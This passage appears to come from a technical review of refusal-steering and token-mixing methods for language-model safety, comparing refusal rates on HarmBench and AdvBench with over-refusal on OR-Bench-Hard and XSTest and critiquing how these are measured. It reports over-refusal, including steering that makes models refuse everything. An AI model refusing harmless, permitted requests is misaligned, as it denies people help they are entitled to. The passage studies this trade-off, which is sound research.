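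The safety score below is the refusal rate on 687 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. OR-Bench-Hard and XSTest measure over-refusal, so lower is better.

| Mixing weight | Safety | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 16.6 | 15.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.10 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.25 | 75.8 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| 0.50 | 91.0 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| 0.75 | 90.4 | 19.2 | 24.0 |

Safety levels off at a weight of 0.50, possibly because the method mostly picks the token with the highest mixed probability instead of sampling. If the main model gives a refusal a 20 percent probability and the helper gives it 95 percent, the refusal becomes the more probable opening once the weight passes 0.4, and raising the weight further changes nothing.

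The best setting depends on which over-refusal test the developer uses. If over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard is limited to 20 percent, the safest setting allowed is 0.75, at which the model refuses 90.4 percent of harmful requests. With the same limit on XSTest, it is 0.25, at which the model refuses only 75.8 percent. If over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard is the second axis, 0.75 dominates 0.25, but with XSTest both are on the front. Chawla and colleagues subtract the OR-Bench-Hard rate from the safety score to get a net score, which is slightly higher at 0.75 than at 0.50 (71.2 to 70.8). If the XSTest rate is subtracted instead, the net score is slightly higher at 0.50 (66.6 to 66.4).

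These differences are small compared with how much the results vary between runs. The main model without the method refused 15.1 percent of OR-Bench-Hard prompts in this sweep but 11.0 percent in another of the team's runs, a gap larger than the whole range across the four mixing weights. At a weight of 0.50, XSTest over-refusal was 24.4 percent in the sweep and 40.0 percent in the main experiment, which lists the same settings. Changing the random seed moved the main result by at most 5.6 points, so something other than the seed probably differed.

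XSTest may also be the wrong measure here. Of its 450 prompts, 200 are harmful, and Chawla and colleagues list all 450 in their results. If their refusal rate covers all of them, a model that correctly refused only the harmful prompts would score 44 percent, and part of the apparent rise in over-refusal is correct behaviour. Calculating the rate from the 250 harmless prompts alone would avoid this problem.

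The safety score has a similar weakness because it counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains a listed phrase such as "I cannot". With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the helper, only 7.1 percent of answers on AdvBench contained a listed phrase, but a judge model rated 99.6 percent of the answers harmless. The plateau also applies only to plain requests. On WildJailbreak, where the harmful part often comes later in a long prompt, the method raised the refusal rate from 13.3 to only 19.7 percent.

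A second sweep varied the number of mixed tokens at a weight of 0.85. Mixing three tokens instead of none raised the refusal rate on the same 687 requests from 27.2 to 89.1 percent, so the opening words determine most refusals. Going from 10 to 20 tokens improved safety by only 0.4 points but raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 23.2 to 32.4 percent.

Neither sweep includes a language understanding score. Chawla and colleagues report a loss of 0.4 points for a mathematics model on school maths problems (GSM8K) and for a medical model on medical questions. Neither is the model used in the sweeps, and the medical model scored only 13.1 percent to begin with. The team also used one candidate and no judge for these answers, but three candidates and a judge for the safety tests. Plotting the two sets of results together would show a setting that nobody tested for both safety and understanding.

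### When mixing hides the right answer

Mixing can appear to destroy a model's ability. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) applied an earlier mixing method to Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, with four different helpers. Its GSM8K scoring takes the final value in the output as the answer. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Helper | Final answer correct | Correct answer elsewhere in the output | Either |
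|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 11.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 16.5% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.8% | 16.7% | 92.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 76.5% | 16.1% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 61.3% | 89.0% |

With Qwen3 as the helper, accuracy fell by 51 points, but 84.8 percent of the outputs marked wrong contained the correct answer. Gan and colleagues trace this to the token that ends an answer. Mathstral reached the solution and would have stopped there, but the helper's probabilities made it continue, and the scoring program then picked up a later number.

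If an output counts as correct whenever the right number appears in it, the tax for Qwen3 falls from 51.3 points to 1.5, and the other three helpers produce a bonus of about 2. That rule is too loose, since a number can appear by chance or as an intermediate step. Still, most of the 51-point loss comes from where the model stops generating. An evaluator who saw only the final score could mistake that loss for lost mathematical ability, but reading a sample of wrong answers from each end of the sweep would quickly reveal the problem.

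### Steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) give the most detailed account of how steering strength affects a model. They analysed a simplified language model mathematically and tested the resulting predictions on eleven real models, steering towards concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy.

As the strength increases, the target concept appears in more of the model's answers, usually along an S-shaped curve that levels off near the top. To measure general damage, the team used cross-entropy, which rises when a model gives less probability to the words that actually come next in ordinary text. Near zero strength, they proved that

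increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ × V × α²

V is the variance of the log ratio between each token's probability after text that shows the concept and its probability after text that doesn't, averaged over contexts. The formula has no linear term in α, so a very small push does almost no damage, but doubling the strength quadruples the damage. The proof assumes a model that has learned its training data perfectly, but the eleven real models showed the same U-shape around zero.

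At very high steering strengths, the damage levels off because the steering vector dominates the model's activations, and the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. On a four-option exam, such a model would give every question the same answer and score about 25 percent.

The team suggests first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then choosing the lower strength that expresses the concept most while keeping lost quality within a fixed limit. A trade-off curve can use the same kind of rule with a limit on lost understanding. That limit should apply to generated answers on understanding tests, because a small rise in cross-entropy doesn't translate into a known number of wrong answers.

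### Side effects that neither axis measures

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models and measured the effects on 18 datasets. They steered refusal, hallucination and bias, and summarised the side effects on everything else as

entanglement = √(average squared change in the other scores)

Entanglement with reasoning stayed below 2 percent whichever behaviour was steered, but other behaviours changed much more. A plot of safety against reasoning would not show these changes. Scores for social behaviours, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell by as much as 76 percent. Suppressing refusals lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26 percent. Steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 25 percent to the right and another's 28 percent to the left.

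The figure for reasoning is low partly because of how the team chose its settings. In the main experiments, they discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Removing that filter made steering more effective against refusals and hallucination but often more than doubled the overall entanglement. However, measurement noise raises the figure because the formula squares the changes. If steering had no effect but each measured change had a standard error of 2 points, the formula would still give an entanglement of about 2 points, so the true effect on reasoning may be close to zero.

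These results compare selected settings rather than a full sweep of steering strengths, and the refusal experiments only steered models in the less safe direction. Siu and colleagues left out steering towards refusal because earlier work found that it makes models refuse everything. Refusing everything is an extreme form of the trade-off, and plotting over-refusal across a range of small steering strengths would show where the trade-off begins.

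One way to avoid blanket refusal is to steer only when a prompt looks risky. Siu and colleagues found that this kept most of the effect on refusals with fewer side effects, but it worked poorly for bias, where the trigger fired on too many ordinary prompts. Gan and colleagues use a similar trigger in their method, CREST, which takes the safety direction from a helper model of a different family. The share of insecure code fell from 18 to 14 percent on 351 prompts, and correct responses on XSTest rose from 92 to 96 percent.

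The paper gives no intervals for these gains. Assuming independent samples, the 95 percent intervals are −1.4 to 9.4 points for the code result and 0.9 to 7.1 for XSTest, so only the XSTest gain is clearly more than chance. GSM8K and medical exam scores were the same to the nearest point with steering on and off, as expected if the trigger rarely fires on exam questions. Gan and colleagues had to tune the maximum strength for each model, to 1.2 for code and mathematics and 0.02 for medicine, so a strength that works on one model may not suit another.
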